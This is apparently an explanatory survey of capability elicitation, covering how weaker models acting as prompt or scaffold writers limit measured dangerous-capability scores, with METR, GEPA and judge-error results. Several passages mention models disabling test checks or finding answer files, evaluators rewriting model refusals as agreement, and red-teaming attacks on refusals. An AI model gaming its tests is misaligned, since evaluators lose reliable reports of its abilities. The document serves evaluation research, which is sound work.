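# Capability elicitation by weaker AI agents and scaffolds: its limits and their effect on measured dangerous capability

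## Capability elicitation and why a test score is a lower bound

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Evaluators do this with better instructions, tools such as a command line, software that organises the model's work, or further training. They need it because a language model's results depend heavily on how people use it. A model that fails an exercise when given only the question can solve it when given a clearer prompt, a way to run code and several attempts.

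AI models now do a growing share of this preparation for other models. When a weaker model prepares a stronger model's test, the score may reflect the weaker model's skill at preparing tests rather than the stronger model's capability. This matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could carry out a severe harm, such as a cyberattack, or give serious help with one. A developer that takes a low score as proof of harmlessness may release a dangerous model.

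### Terms

The *target* is the model whose abilities the evaluator wants to measure. The *elicitor* is the person, model or agent that writes the prompts, software or training data for the target.

A *scaffold*, or harness, is the program around a model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple one. The program sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes out its reasoning and names its next action. The program runs that action on a virtual machine, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model returns an answer or gets stuck. A model running in such a loop is an *agent*. The word "scaffold" comes from developmental psychology, where it means outside support that helps a learner do more than they could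 alone (*Evolution Fine-Tuning*, 2026). A scaffold doesn't change the model itself, so any gain under one comes from the model and the program together.

*Fine-tuning* is additional training after the large initial run, usually on far less data. It changes the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output.

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between s(e), the score a target gets under a particular preparation e, and s*, the highest score it would get under any feasible preparation. The gap, s* − s(e), cannot be negative because e is itself one of the feasible preparations. The evaluator observes s(e) but cannot observe s* directly. Leaving chance and cheating aside, the measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the target can do.

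The level of elicitation should suit the purpose of the test, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI testing programmes. For a customer-service product, that level may be ordinary use. A test for dangerous capabilities needs strong elicitation, because a determined attacker will not stop at the default settings.

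### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes two meanings of saying that a model "can" do something. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. The paper's example is translating single French words into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because success would then show only that the model can look words up.

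The example matters when elicitors differ in strength. A weak elicitor may miss the prompt that works, which makes the score too low, while a strong one may write its own knowledge of the task into the prompt or scaffold, so that part of the score reflects the elicitor's ability rather than the tested model's.

The boundary between a model and its scaffolding is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They identify the model with its core mathematical function and count scaffolding among the background conditions of the test, but they hold that a sufficiently complex scaffold, one that chains many model calls together, amounts to a new model. On that view, a high score under an elaborate scaffold is evidence about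 the model and scaffold combined. That combination is often the right thing to assess when judging risk, since an attacker could build it too.

Fine-tuning makes it even harder to tell whether a model already had an ability, because training can either surface an ability or create one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent capability and an absent one may both start from the same score. They propose distinguishing the two by measuring how much information the training writes into the weights. Their method goes through the training examples in order and records the model's prediction error on each one before the model learns from it. If ℓᵢ is the error on the i-th example and L is the finished model's average error on fresh data, the excess description length is the sum of ℓᵢ − L over all examples. If a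 small amount of information unlocks a broad ability, the ability was probably there already, because teaching a new one takes more information. The support so far consists of proofs and toy models, so the measure clarifies the distinction but does not yet settle real cases.

### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

A model can do a task if at least one reasonable preparation leads to success, so a single genuine success rate, properly measured, is enough to establish the capability. Showing that the model cannot do the task would mean showing that every reasonable preparation fails, and nobody can try them all. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise conclude that a hard-to-find prompt might always exist, and that a capability is *hidden* from any evaluator who does not know the prompt that brings it out. They cite models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as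 uneducated.

Many failures have little to do with a model's ability. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, sorts failures in its elicitation guidelines by how easily an evaluator could fix them. "Spurious" failures have a simple, general fix. Examples include a bug that cuts off the task instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits an answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent. METR advises evaluators to fix these and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" fall in between, because a fix that helps on one kind of task hurts on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget before it finishes.

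Even a "real" failure is weak evidence of inability, since METR acknowledges that an insufficiently sophisticated scaffold may have caused it. METR presented the scheme as informed guesswork and had not run a full evaluation with it.

A high score proves ability only if the target did the work. METR's guidelines warn of memorised solutions and lucky guesses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that models may find answer files left in the test environment or disable the checks that would fail them. A test can also be easier than the job it represents. In March 2026 METR reported on code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, so a pass doesn't prove that an agent can write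 acceptable code.

Safety decisions need an upper bound on what a model can do, but a test score gives only a lower bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. The evaluator chooses the measure, builds a similar but safer task, elicits the best performance on it, and extrapolates from the result. The upper bound depends mostly on the elicitation step, and it holds only if the evaluator can argue that no relevant person would have elicited more.

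### METR's early measurements

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks related to autonomous replication, an agent's ability to acquire resources and spread copies of itself. When a model refused a step, a human overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement so the model would continue, because the aim was to test ability rather than willingness. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the researchers wrote that the results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". Someone else could fine-tune the same model, write a better scaffold or build tools suited to it.

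In March 2024 METR tried to measure how much such improvements helped. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop them, including programming, system administration and question answering, with a limit of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) per task. The first agents shared a basic scaffold but used different versions of GPT-4, from the raw pre-trained model to OpenAI's June 2023 release. For the later agents, METR kept the June model and improved the scaffold. It first added a chat format, then tools for browsing, file editing and vision, and finally a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step.

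| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, basic scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 GPT-4, all tools and action selection | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's further training produced a large gain, about the same as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 under the full scaffold. METR's scaffold work added eight points, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that large gains are hard to find once a developer has trained a model competently for agent work, though it still expected "substantial headroom". It had tried a limited set of techniques and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted interface. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably inflated the measured gain from OpenAI's training.

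A score also depends on how well the elicitor chooses a scaffold. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so an evaluator who had picked either would have reported GPT-4 as less capable. The elicitors in all these runs were people, and the models are now several generations old, but scaffolding can still change a score substantially. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that scaffolds written by stronger AI agents raised the small model GPT-5.4-mini's score on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs by an average of 0.275, with a best score of 0.912. Which agent wrote the scaffold was one of the main influences on the result.

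### The usual techniques and what they are worth

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists five kinds of technique in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*:

- prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break the task into parts
- access to tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- generating several candidate answers and choosing the best
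- an agent scaffold that guides repeated refinement or decisions
- several copies of the model that criticise or debate one another

The Institute adds that elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times the computation in training would. Epoch AI gives the same range in its web summary of *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a December 2023 paper by Davidson, Denain and colleagues.

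The paper measures a technique's benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For instance, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used more than 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Where fine-tuning was necessary, it typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training.

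Five to twenty is a rough summary of these estimates. Most of the techniques surveyed came out above 5, some came out above 20, and many of the figures are minimums. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not put high confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also holds only for particular benchmarks, whereas extra training compute tends to help everywhere. The models studied date from 2023 or earlier. Leading models now have a built-in reasoning mode, so their starting scores already include some of the gain that prompting once added, and the old multiplier can't be assumed to hold for them without new measurements.

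### Why evaluators hand the work to models

Elicitation by hand is slow. METR's *autonomy evals guide* estimates that a small, experienced team could carry out its procedure on a model within a month, and warns that finding and correcting failures takes a lot of labour. Developers release new models every few weeks or months (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*). There are also few specialists. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the staff of the AI Security Institute, one of the largest government efforts of its kind, at roughly 100.

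The settings also multiply, so ten prompts, five scaffolds and three levels of reasoning effort make 150 combinations. Trying each combination once on each of 195 tasks, the size of METR's task set in 2024, would take 29,250 runs for a single model. Reading transcripts to find out why runs failed would take further work.

A language model can write prompts and read transcripts faster than any human team. Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already lets evaluators refine prompts by hand or with a language model, provided they tune on different test items from those used for the final score. Redwood Research judges a human red team, a group that plays the attacker, by whether it is more capable than the attackers it stands in for. When a model takes over the team's work, the same comparison applies to the model.

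## How one model elicits another, and where its skill could set a limit

A model that elicits another model usually works by trial and error. The elicitor proposes a change to the target's prompt, tools or control flow, and the target attempts a set of tasks with that change. A scorer scores the attempts. The elicitor reads the scores and the transcripts, then proposes another change. When the budget runs out, the evaluator keeps the configuration with the best score.

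### The loop in symbols

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the goal of this search as

max over H of J(M, H), where J(M, H) = E[r(y, x)]

Here M is the target, H is its scaffold, x is a task, y is the transcript of the target's attempt, and r is the score for that attempt. J(M, H) is the average score the target would get with that scaffold across all tasks of the same kind. The search can change H but not M.

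Shi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PluginRSI*, describe a single round. The elicitor receives the best scaffold so far and transcripts of the target using it, then writes a new scaffold, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher. Nobody can observe J directly, so the loop estimates it on one set of tasks, and the researchers then test the winning scaffold on tasks not used in the search. For SWE-bench Verified, they searched on 400 tasks and held back 100.

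Kim and colleagues ran their loop with Meta-Harness, a system in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and transcripts of earlier scaffolds before it writes the next. Each search ran for 20 rounds with up to two proposals per round, so it produced at most 40 candidates. Their elicitor was Claude Opus 5, and one of their targets was Qwen3-8B, a far weaker model. When an evaluator uses an older model to test a new one, the elicitor is instead the weaker model.

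### Five sources of shortfall

The elicitation gap after such a search splits into three losses, none of which can be negative:

gap = (s* − s_space) + (s_space − s_found) + (s_found − s_kept)

As before, s* is the best score under any feasible preparation. s_space is the best score that any scaffold in the search space could reach, s_found is the best true score among the candidates, and s_kept is the true score of the candidate the evaluator keeps. Five things can widen the gap.

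| Source of shortfall | Example | Does the elicitor's skill matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | The target needs fine-tuning, but the elicitor may edit only the prompt | No, the evaluator sets the space |
| Quality of proposals | The elicitor never writes the instruction the target needs | Yes |
| Reading of feedback | The elicitor blames the target's reasoning when a tool is broken | Yes |
| Reliability of the score | The scorer rejects correct answers | Only if the elicitor does the scoring |
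| Budget | The search ends before the useful idea comes up | Partly, since a better elicitor needs fewer trials |

Changing the scaffold can elicit surprisingly more from a model. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. One question required identifying the producer of the film *Blow Out*. Under the starting scaffold, the model's second search restated the question and never found the article on the producer, George Litto, in 128 attempts. Under the optimised scaffold, the second search used the name that the first search had found. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. The model's weights and the search engine were the same throughout.

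Other abilities may lie outside the search space. *WHALE* (2026) compares scaffold search with updates to the model's weights. On questions that involve looking things up, scaffold search matched the best accuracy of the weight updates with 5.79% as many runs. On maths, scaffold search reached 0.42%, compared with 15.42% for weight updates. If no scaffold could have closed most of that difference, a more skilled elicitor would not have helped.

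A faulty scorer can mislead any elicitor. Kim and colleagues found that exact-match marking rejected the answer "Marcy Playground was formed first" because the answer key held only the band's name. Qwen3-32B scored below the smaller Qwen3-8B under exact matching, but above it when they accepted correct answers inside longer sentences. A search guided by exact matching would have rewarded scaffolds for shortening answers.

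A good score on the search tasks can also reflect luck, or tricks that work only on those tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models rewrite their own scaffolds using 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The researchers chose the best version on 10 more tasks and tested it on another 34. The original and new scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on those 34 tasks.

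The search procedure also affects the result when the elicitor stays the same. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra two ways to improve a scaffold for SWE-bench Verified. Rewriting the whole program with Meta-Harness led to a score of 55% on the held-out tasks. Their own method, which improves small components separately and keeps the useful ones in a library, led to 65%.

### Three claims about the elicitor's skill

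People can mean different things when they say a weak elicitor limits a test. Let c(E) be elicitor E's own score on the tasks and s(E, M) be target M's score after elicitation by E.

- The strong claim is that the target cannot score above the elicitor's own level: s(E, M) ≤ c(E).
- The graded claim is that, for a given budget, s(E, M) rises with E's skill.
- The null claim is that skill stops mattering once there is enough search, so every elicitor ends at the same s(E, M).

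The strong claim implies that a weak elicitor would miss every ability beyond its own, while the null claim implies that evaluators could use the cheapest model available as the elicitor and spend the savings on more trials.

### Why the strong claim fails

A strong target can outscore a weak elicitor before any elicitation begins, and the evaluator can always keep the starting scaffold if the elicitor's changes don't help. The elicitor's own score therefore doesn't limit the target's measured score. A weak elicitor can also improve the target's score if it has a *verifier*, a procedure that can score an attempt correctly without being able to produce a successful one.

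In many hacking exercises the agent has to retrieve a flag, a secret string stored on the machine it attacks. A few lines of code can check the flag without being able to find it. Suppose the target keeps failing because it gives up after one error message. An elicitor that could not break into the machine itself may still propose the instruction "read the error, correct the command and try again". The target then retrieves the flag, the check confirms it and the loop keeps the instruction. The elicitor did not need to know how to carry out the attack or why its instruction worked.

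Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, varied the elicitor and the target separately. They tested seven models as elicitors for three targets, on benchmarks of software repair, tool use and mixed practical tasks. Among the elicitors, Qwen3-32B solved 3.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks by itself and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 74.2%. Yet the average gains the seven elicitors produced in the targets differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark.

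The same experiment contradicts the strong claim. Opus 4.6 with its least helpful elicitor outscored Qwen3-235B with its most helpful one by at least 18.6 points on every benchmark. Qwen3-235B reached about 40% on SWE-bench Verified after elicitation, so Opus must have scored above 58% whichever model wrote its scaffold. If the strong claim were true, Opus would have scored no more than 3.6% with a scaffold written by Qwen3-32B.

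One of the smaller tasks shows how a weak elicitor can help. Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 on a data-processing exercise because it left out a filter for one type of event. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B then wrote a set of reusable instructions based on earlier runs. Opus scored 1.0 with those instructions, as it did with a set it had written itself. The two sets prescribed the same steps. Lin and colleagues used the 9B model only as an elicitor, so they did not test whether it could solve the exercise alone.

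These results are also the best evidence for the null claim, but the experiment's design probably narrowed the differences between elicitors. Lin and colleagues scored each batch of tasks before the elicitor could learn from it, then averaged over all the batches, so the average includes early batches run with scaffolds that had barely changed, whichever model was the elicitor. The strongest target also had little room to improve on software repair, where its largest gain was 2.6 points. On the tool-use benchmark, Qwen3-235B's final score varied by 5.1 points depending on the elicitor.

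### How far search can replace skill

A simple calculation shows when more trials make up for a lack of skill. Suppose the target will succeed if its prompt contains one particular idea, and each of the elicitor's proposals contains that idea with probability q. All N proposals miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance that at least one contains it is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If each proposal from a skilled elicitor has a 5% chance of containing the idea (q = 0.05), the elicitor finds it within 100 proposals 99.4% of the time. A less skilled elicitor with q = 0.0005 finds it about 4.9% of the time. To reach a 99% chance, the skilled elicitor needs 90 proposals and the less skilled one needs about 9,200. The evaluator must then run the target 4,500 times with the skilled elicitor and about 460,000 times with the less skilled one, if it tries each proposal on 50 tasks.

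The null claim is therefore correct for a search with unlimited candidates, as long as q is above zero and a verifier recognises success. Real searches stop well short of that. With the 40 candidates that Kim and colleagues allowed, the two elicitors would find the idea 87% and 2% of the time, so the graded claim is much more accurate at that budget.

The formula assumes that proposals are independent. Shi and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting can converge on similar designs, and 100 variations on one design may offer little more than a single proposal. The value of q also differs across tasks, so an average can mislead. If q is 0.1 on half the tasks and zero on the rest, the average is 0.05, but 100 proposals will include the needed idea on only half the tasks.

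Repeated attempts at a task show the same effect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has an average success rate of 27% per attempt across 128 maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured result was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

Feedback that registers partial progress can help the elicitor. Suppose the target needs three separate changes, and each appears in a proposal with probability 0.1. If the score rises only when all three are present in the same proposal, the elicitor needs 1,000 proposals on average. If the score rises with each change, the elicitor can find them one after another in about 30. Finer scores may help explain why Wang and colleagues had better results with games than with command-line tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of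 unfamiliar puzzle games that give continuous feedback, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it revised its play under a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could also rewrite the scaffold.

Not all direct comparisons of elicitors agree with Lin and colleagues. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports a search for better scaffolds on SEC-bench, a benchmark of software-security tasks. The target, Gemma-4-31B, scored 41.5% at the start, 68.2% with a scaffold written by Muse-Glimmer-30B, and 48.0% with one it wrote itself. Muse-Glimmer-30B solved 87.5% of the benchmark by itself, so here the more helpful elicitor was much stronger than the target. The researchers suggest that an elicitor must be stronger than its target to diagnose the target's failures. One target and two elicitors are too few to establish that rule, and Gemma's gain of 6.5 points from its own scaffold shows that an equally strong elicitor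 can still help.

A more skilled elicitor may also produce gains more reliably. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 produced the best average, maximum and worst-case gains of the elicitors compared on BFCL, a benchmark that tests how well models call software functions. Cheaper elicitors were useful for exploring ideas, but stronger ones were the safer choice when the final scaffold had to be reliably better. An evaluator who can run only one search has reason to care about the worst case. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) makes such comparisons fairer by giving five elicitors the same target, verifier and budget.

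### When the elicitor judges the answers

Without a verifier, the elicitor has to decide for itself whether an attempt succeeded. One of the candidates may contain the right idea, but the elicitor still has to recognise it.

Iyengar derives an exact formula for choosing among a model's answers, and it applies equally to choosing among proposals. Let τ be the probability that the judge accepts a good proposal and f the probability that it accepts a bad one. If the elicitor picks at random from the proposals it has accepted, the chance of ending up with a good one cannot exceed

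τq / (τq + f(1 − q))

More proposals bring the result closer to this ceiling but don't raise it. The table gives the ceiling for the two elicitors above, assuming each accepts 90% of good proposals.

| Chance that a proposal is good (q) | Judge accepts no bad proposals | Judge accepts 1% of them | Judge accepts 20% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 83% | 19% |
| 0.0005 | 100% | 4% | 0.2% |

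With a verifier, the skilled elicitor was almost certain to succeed after 100 proposals. If the verifier accepts one bad proposal in five, the elicitor will choose correctly less than a fifth of the time, however long it searches. The weaker elicitor does badly even with a verifier that accepts only 1% of bad proposals, because so few of its proposals are good. *NOVA* (2026) argues similarly that when a loop builds on its own earlier results and the false-positive rate stays fixed, invalid candidates can enter the kept set faster than genuine ones.

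Trying each scaffold on many tasks removes some of these errors. If the judge is equally lenient towards every scaffold, the expected judged score is f + (τ − f)J, which still rises with the true score J. With enough runs, the best scaffold then gets the highest judged score. Iyengar likewise shows that an error shared by all the options does not harm the choice between them.

A lenient judge can mislead the elicitor when its leniency varies between scaffolds. Suppose scaffold A has a true score of 30% and the judge accepts 20% of its wrong answers. Scaffold B has a true score of 20%, but it makes the target sound more confident, so the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers in both cases, A appears to score 41% and B 50%. The elicitor therefore picks B, the worse scaffold. More runs make this mistake more likely, because they measure the apparent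 scores more precisely.

Judging errors of this kind are common and depend on the judge's skill. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that language models tended to accept answers when in doubt, small models more than large ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes newer judges that still gave too many marks to plausible maths solutions, sometimes after naming the student's key error.

Asking more judges does not always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of maths problems. Taking a majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure raised the final score by up to 4.8 points.

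Taking a vote among the target's own answers can't replace a verifier either. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems and found that for many of them, correct answers were rare, so the most common answer was wrong. Voting can therefore miss rare successes, which are often what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities most needs to notice.

Automatic tests fall between a perfect verifier and a fallible judge. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) contrast proof checkers, which never accept a wrong proof, with unit tests, which can miss bugs. They found that programs that passed the tests were more likely to be wrong if they came from weaker models. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass and found that it rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o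 on a set of short programming exercises. Both findings can hold because a weak model writes so few correct programs that even a few false passes make up a large share of its passes. Iyengar's finding is more worrying for a weak elicitor with a strong target, because a stronger target's mistakes are harder to catch.

Wang and colleagues measured how much worse elicitation works without the verifier. They gave three models up to five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, once with the benchmark's unit tests as feedback and once with only the model's own judgement. Each model was both elicitor and target.

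| Method | Own judgement | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five attempts, choose the best | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Rewrite the scaffold over five rounds | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Choosing among five attempts added 14.4 points with the tests and 4.1 when the models relied on their own judgement, a little over a quarter of the available gain. Rewriting the scaffold without tests lowered the average slightly, and GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Even with tests, rewriting did much worse than trying again. Some of what looks like skilled elicitation may therefore come from giving the target more attempts.

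How an elicitor's poor judgement during the search affects the reported result depends on who marks the final test. If the scorer is reliable, the target looks weaker than it is. If the elicitor also marks the final answers, its leniency can raise the score and hide this underestimate. Hacking exercises with flags largely avoid this problem because a program can check the flag, but a person or a model often marks the answers to open-ended biology questions.

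## Prompts written by a model weaker than its target

The prompt is the simplest thing an elicitor can change, because rewriting it requires no access to the target's weights and no changes to its tools or control flow. Most direct comparisons between stronger and weaker elicitors therefore come from research on prompts.

### How automatic prompt optimisation works

Early prompt-optimization methods used only scores. OPRO (2023) gave a language model a list of recent prompts with their scores and asked it for a better one, as Tang, Wang and colleagues describe in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024). The list showed which wordings had done better, but not how the target model had gone wrong.

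Later methods added reflection, in which the writer reads the target's failed attempts and explains them before revising the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built this into an evolutionary search. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, divides the example tasks into a feedback set and a validation set and scores the starting prompt on every validation task. It then repeats five steps:

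1. Pick a prompt from the pool. Only prompts with the best score on at least one validation task are eligible, and those that lead on more tasks have a higher chance.
2. Run the target with that prompt on a few feedback tasks. Record its reasoning, tool calls, answers and scores, plus any text from the scorer, such as a compiler error.
3. Show this record to the elicitor, which works out what in the prompt led to the failures and writes a new version.
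4. Run the target on the same tasks with the new prompt, and discard it unless the score has risen.
5. Score the new prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average. Keeping prompts that excel on only a few tasks stops the search from settling too early. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 for a version that always revised the current best prompt.

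One of the prompts GEPA improved was for the second search in HotpotQA. The starting prompt told the model to produce a search query from the question and a summary of the first article. GEPA's version told GPT-4.1 Mini to search for what the first article lacked and not to rephrase the original question. It included an example in which the summary has the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for the region. Rephrasing the question is the mistake that kept Qwen3-8B from finding the producer of *Blow Out*.

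The elicitor's skill matters most in the third step. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-8B, the average rewrite after reflection gained about ten times as much as the average merge of two earlier prompts, GEPA's other operation. Older models seem to have been too weak for reflection to help. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to reflect on failures, the resulting prompts did slightly worse than those based on scores alone in all 15 comparisons, which they attributed to the models' limited ability to reflect. Agrawal and colleagues credit GEPA's results partly to better self-reflection in newer models.

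The validation step can also reward luck. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimate how large an improvement a search will appear to find when none of its candidates is really better. With k candidates and n validation tasks, the best candidate will seem to gain about

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the candidate's score and the original's. In one run, 20 candidates competed on 50 maths problems with σ = 0.24, which gives 8.3 points. The optimiser, SkillOpt, gained 6 points on those problems and 0.4 on new ones. An elicitor that proposes nothing useful can therefore still seem to make progress.

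### What a stronger writer adds

Tang and colleagues paired two writers with five targets. Their optimiser, GPO, gives the writer the most relevant earlier prompts and their scores. It also limits how many words the writer may change, and tightens that limit as the search goes on. The table gives the targets' average scores on four tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems.

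| Target | No instruction | GPT-3.5 writes the prompt | GPT-4 writes the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B | 15.75 | 23.35 | 25.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.29 | 43.75 | 44.97 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.97 | 44.83 | 46.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.48 | 67.02 | 67.80 |
| GPT-4 | 72.87 | 76.56 | 78.65 |

GPT-4 wrote better prompts than GPT-3.5 for every target, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. When GPT-4 was the target, GPT-3.5's prompt raised its score by 3.7 points and GPT-4's own prompt raised it by 5.8, so the weaker writer achieved about 64% of the stronger writer's gain. With GPT-3.5's prompt, GPT-4 scored 76.56, well above any score GPT-3.5 reached itself, which is further evidence against the strong claim that a target cannot outscore its elicitor.

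Tang and colleagues conclude that prompt optimisation needs a capable writer. Their results with five older methods support this less clearly, since GPT-4 wrote a worse prompt than GPT-3.5 in 7 of 25 comparisons. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of writer. With GPT-4 as the target, prompts written by GPT-3.5 using GPO scored 76.56, while those written by GPT-4 using the older methods scored between 74.13 and 76.67. An evaluator who has only a weak elicitor can make up much of the loss by using a better optimisation method.

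Training the prompt writer is another way to make up for its weakness. *WST* (Ge, Li and Huang, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write instructions for a maths model with 7 billion. The small model's reward was the change its instructions made to the target's average score. Its instructions improved the target's results only after this training. Instructions from GPT-4o, which had no such training, slightly lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Writing useful instructions is evidently a different skill from solving the problems, and a small model can learn it from the target's successes and failures.

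A weak model has a harder time writing good prompts if it never sees the target's results. In *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, MePO, to rewrite each question once before the target answers it. MePO raised the average score across five benchmarks by 6.6 points for Llama-2-13B, 2.7 for Tulu-2-70B and 0.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The paper describes MePO as consistently matching or improving larger models' performance, but Llama-3.3-70B lost 2.7 and 1.2 points on two sets of school science questions. It had started above 92% on both, so it had little room to improve.

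Rewriting also makes the target depend on the elicitor's understanding of the question. One problem given to MePO described phones bought in instalments with "2% interest", without specifying whether the rate was monthly or total. MePO added the word "total". This was a sensible reading, but a weak elicitor that misreads a harder question will pass its mistake on to a target that might have understood the original.

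The much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored the responses that determined MePO's training examples, so MePO doesn't show what a weak model can do unaided. *PromptTailor* (2025) reports a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter prompt writer, whose prompts helped weaker targets most but also somewhat improved Llama-3 70B's results.

A scaling study of red-teaming by language models found that attacks succeed less often once the target is more capable than the attacker. But the study measured how well one model overcomes another's refusals. A weaker model that fails at this may still write prompts that improve a stronger model's performance on tasks it doesn't refuse.

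### Reusing a prompt on another model

In GPO, the weaker writer learned how each prompt affected the target. Agrawal and colleagues tested prompts written without that feedback. They ran the whole GEPA search with Qwen3-8B as both writer and target, then gave the finished prompts to GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six benchmarks rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 when it wrote its own prompts. Qwen3-8B's prompts also did better than those from older optimisers run directly on GPT-4.1 Mini, the best of which gained 6.1 points.

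The average hides large differences between the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, starting prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini, starting prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini's gain, own prompt | GPT-4.1 Mini's gain, Qwen3-8B's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 42.33 | 38.00 | 31.00 | 27.67 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 78.57 | 15.90 | 11.48 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 46.33 | 5.34 | 8.34 |
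| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 47.79 | 4.93 | 2.04 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.33 | 49.33 | 10.00 | 3.34 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 58.20 | 5.93 | 1.11 |

Qwen3-8B started ahead on HotpotQA and PUPA, and its prompts achieved 89% and 72% of the available gain. On the two maths benchmarks, where it started well behind, they achieved 33% and 19%. This roughly fits the graded claim that a target's score rises with its elicitor's skill. HoVer is an exception, and the AIME-2025 figures are noisy because the benchmark has only 30 problems.

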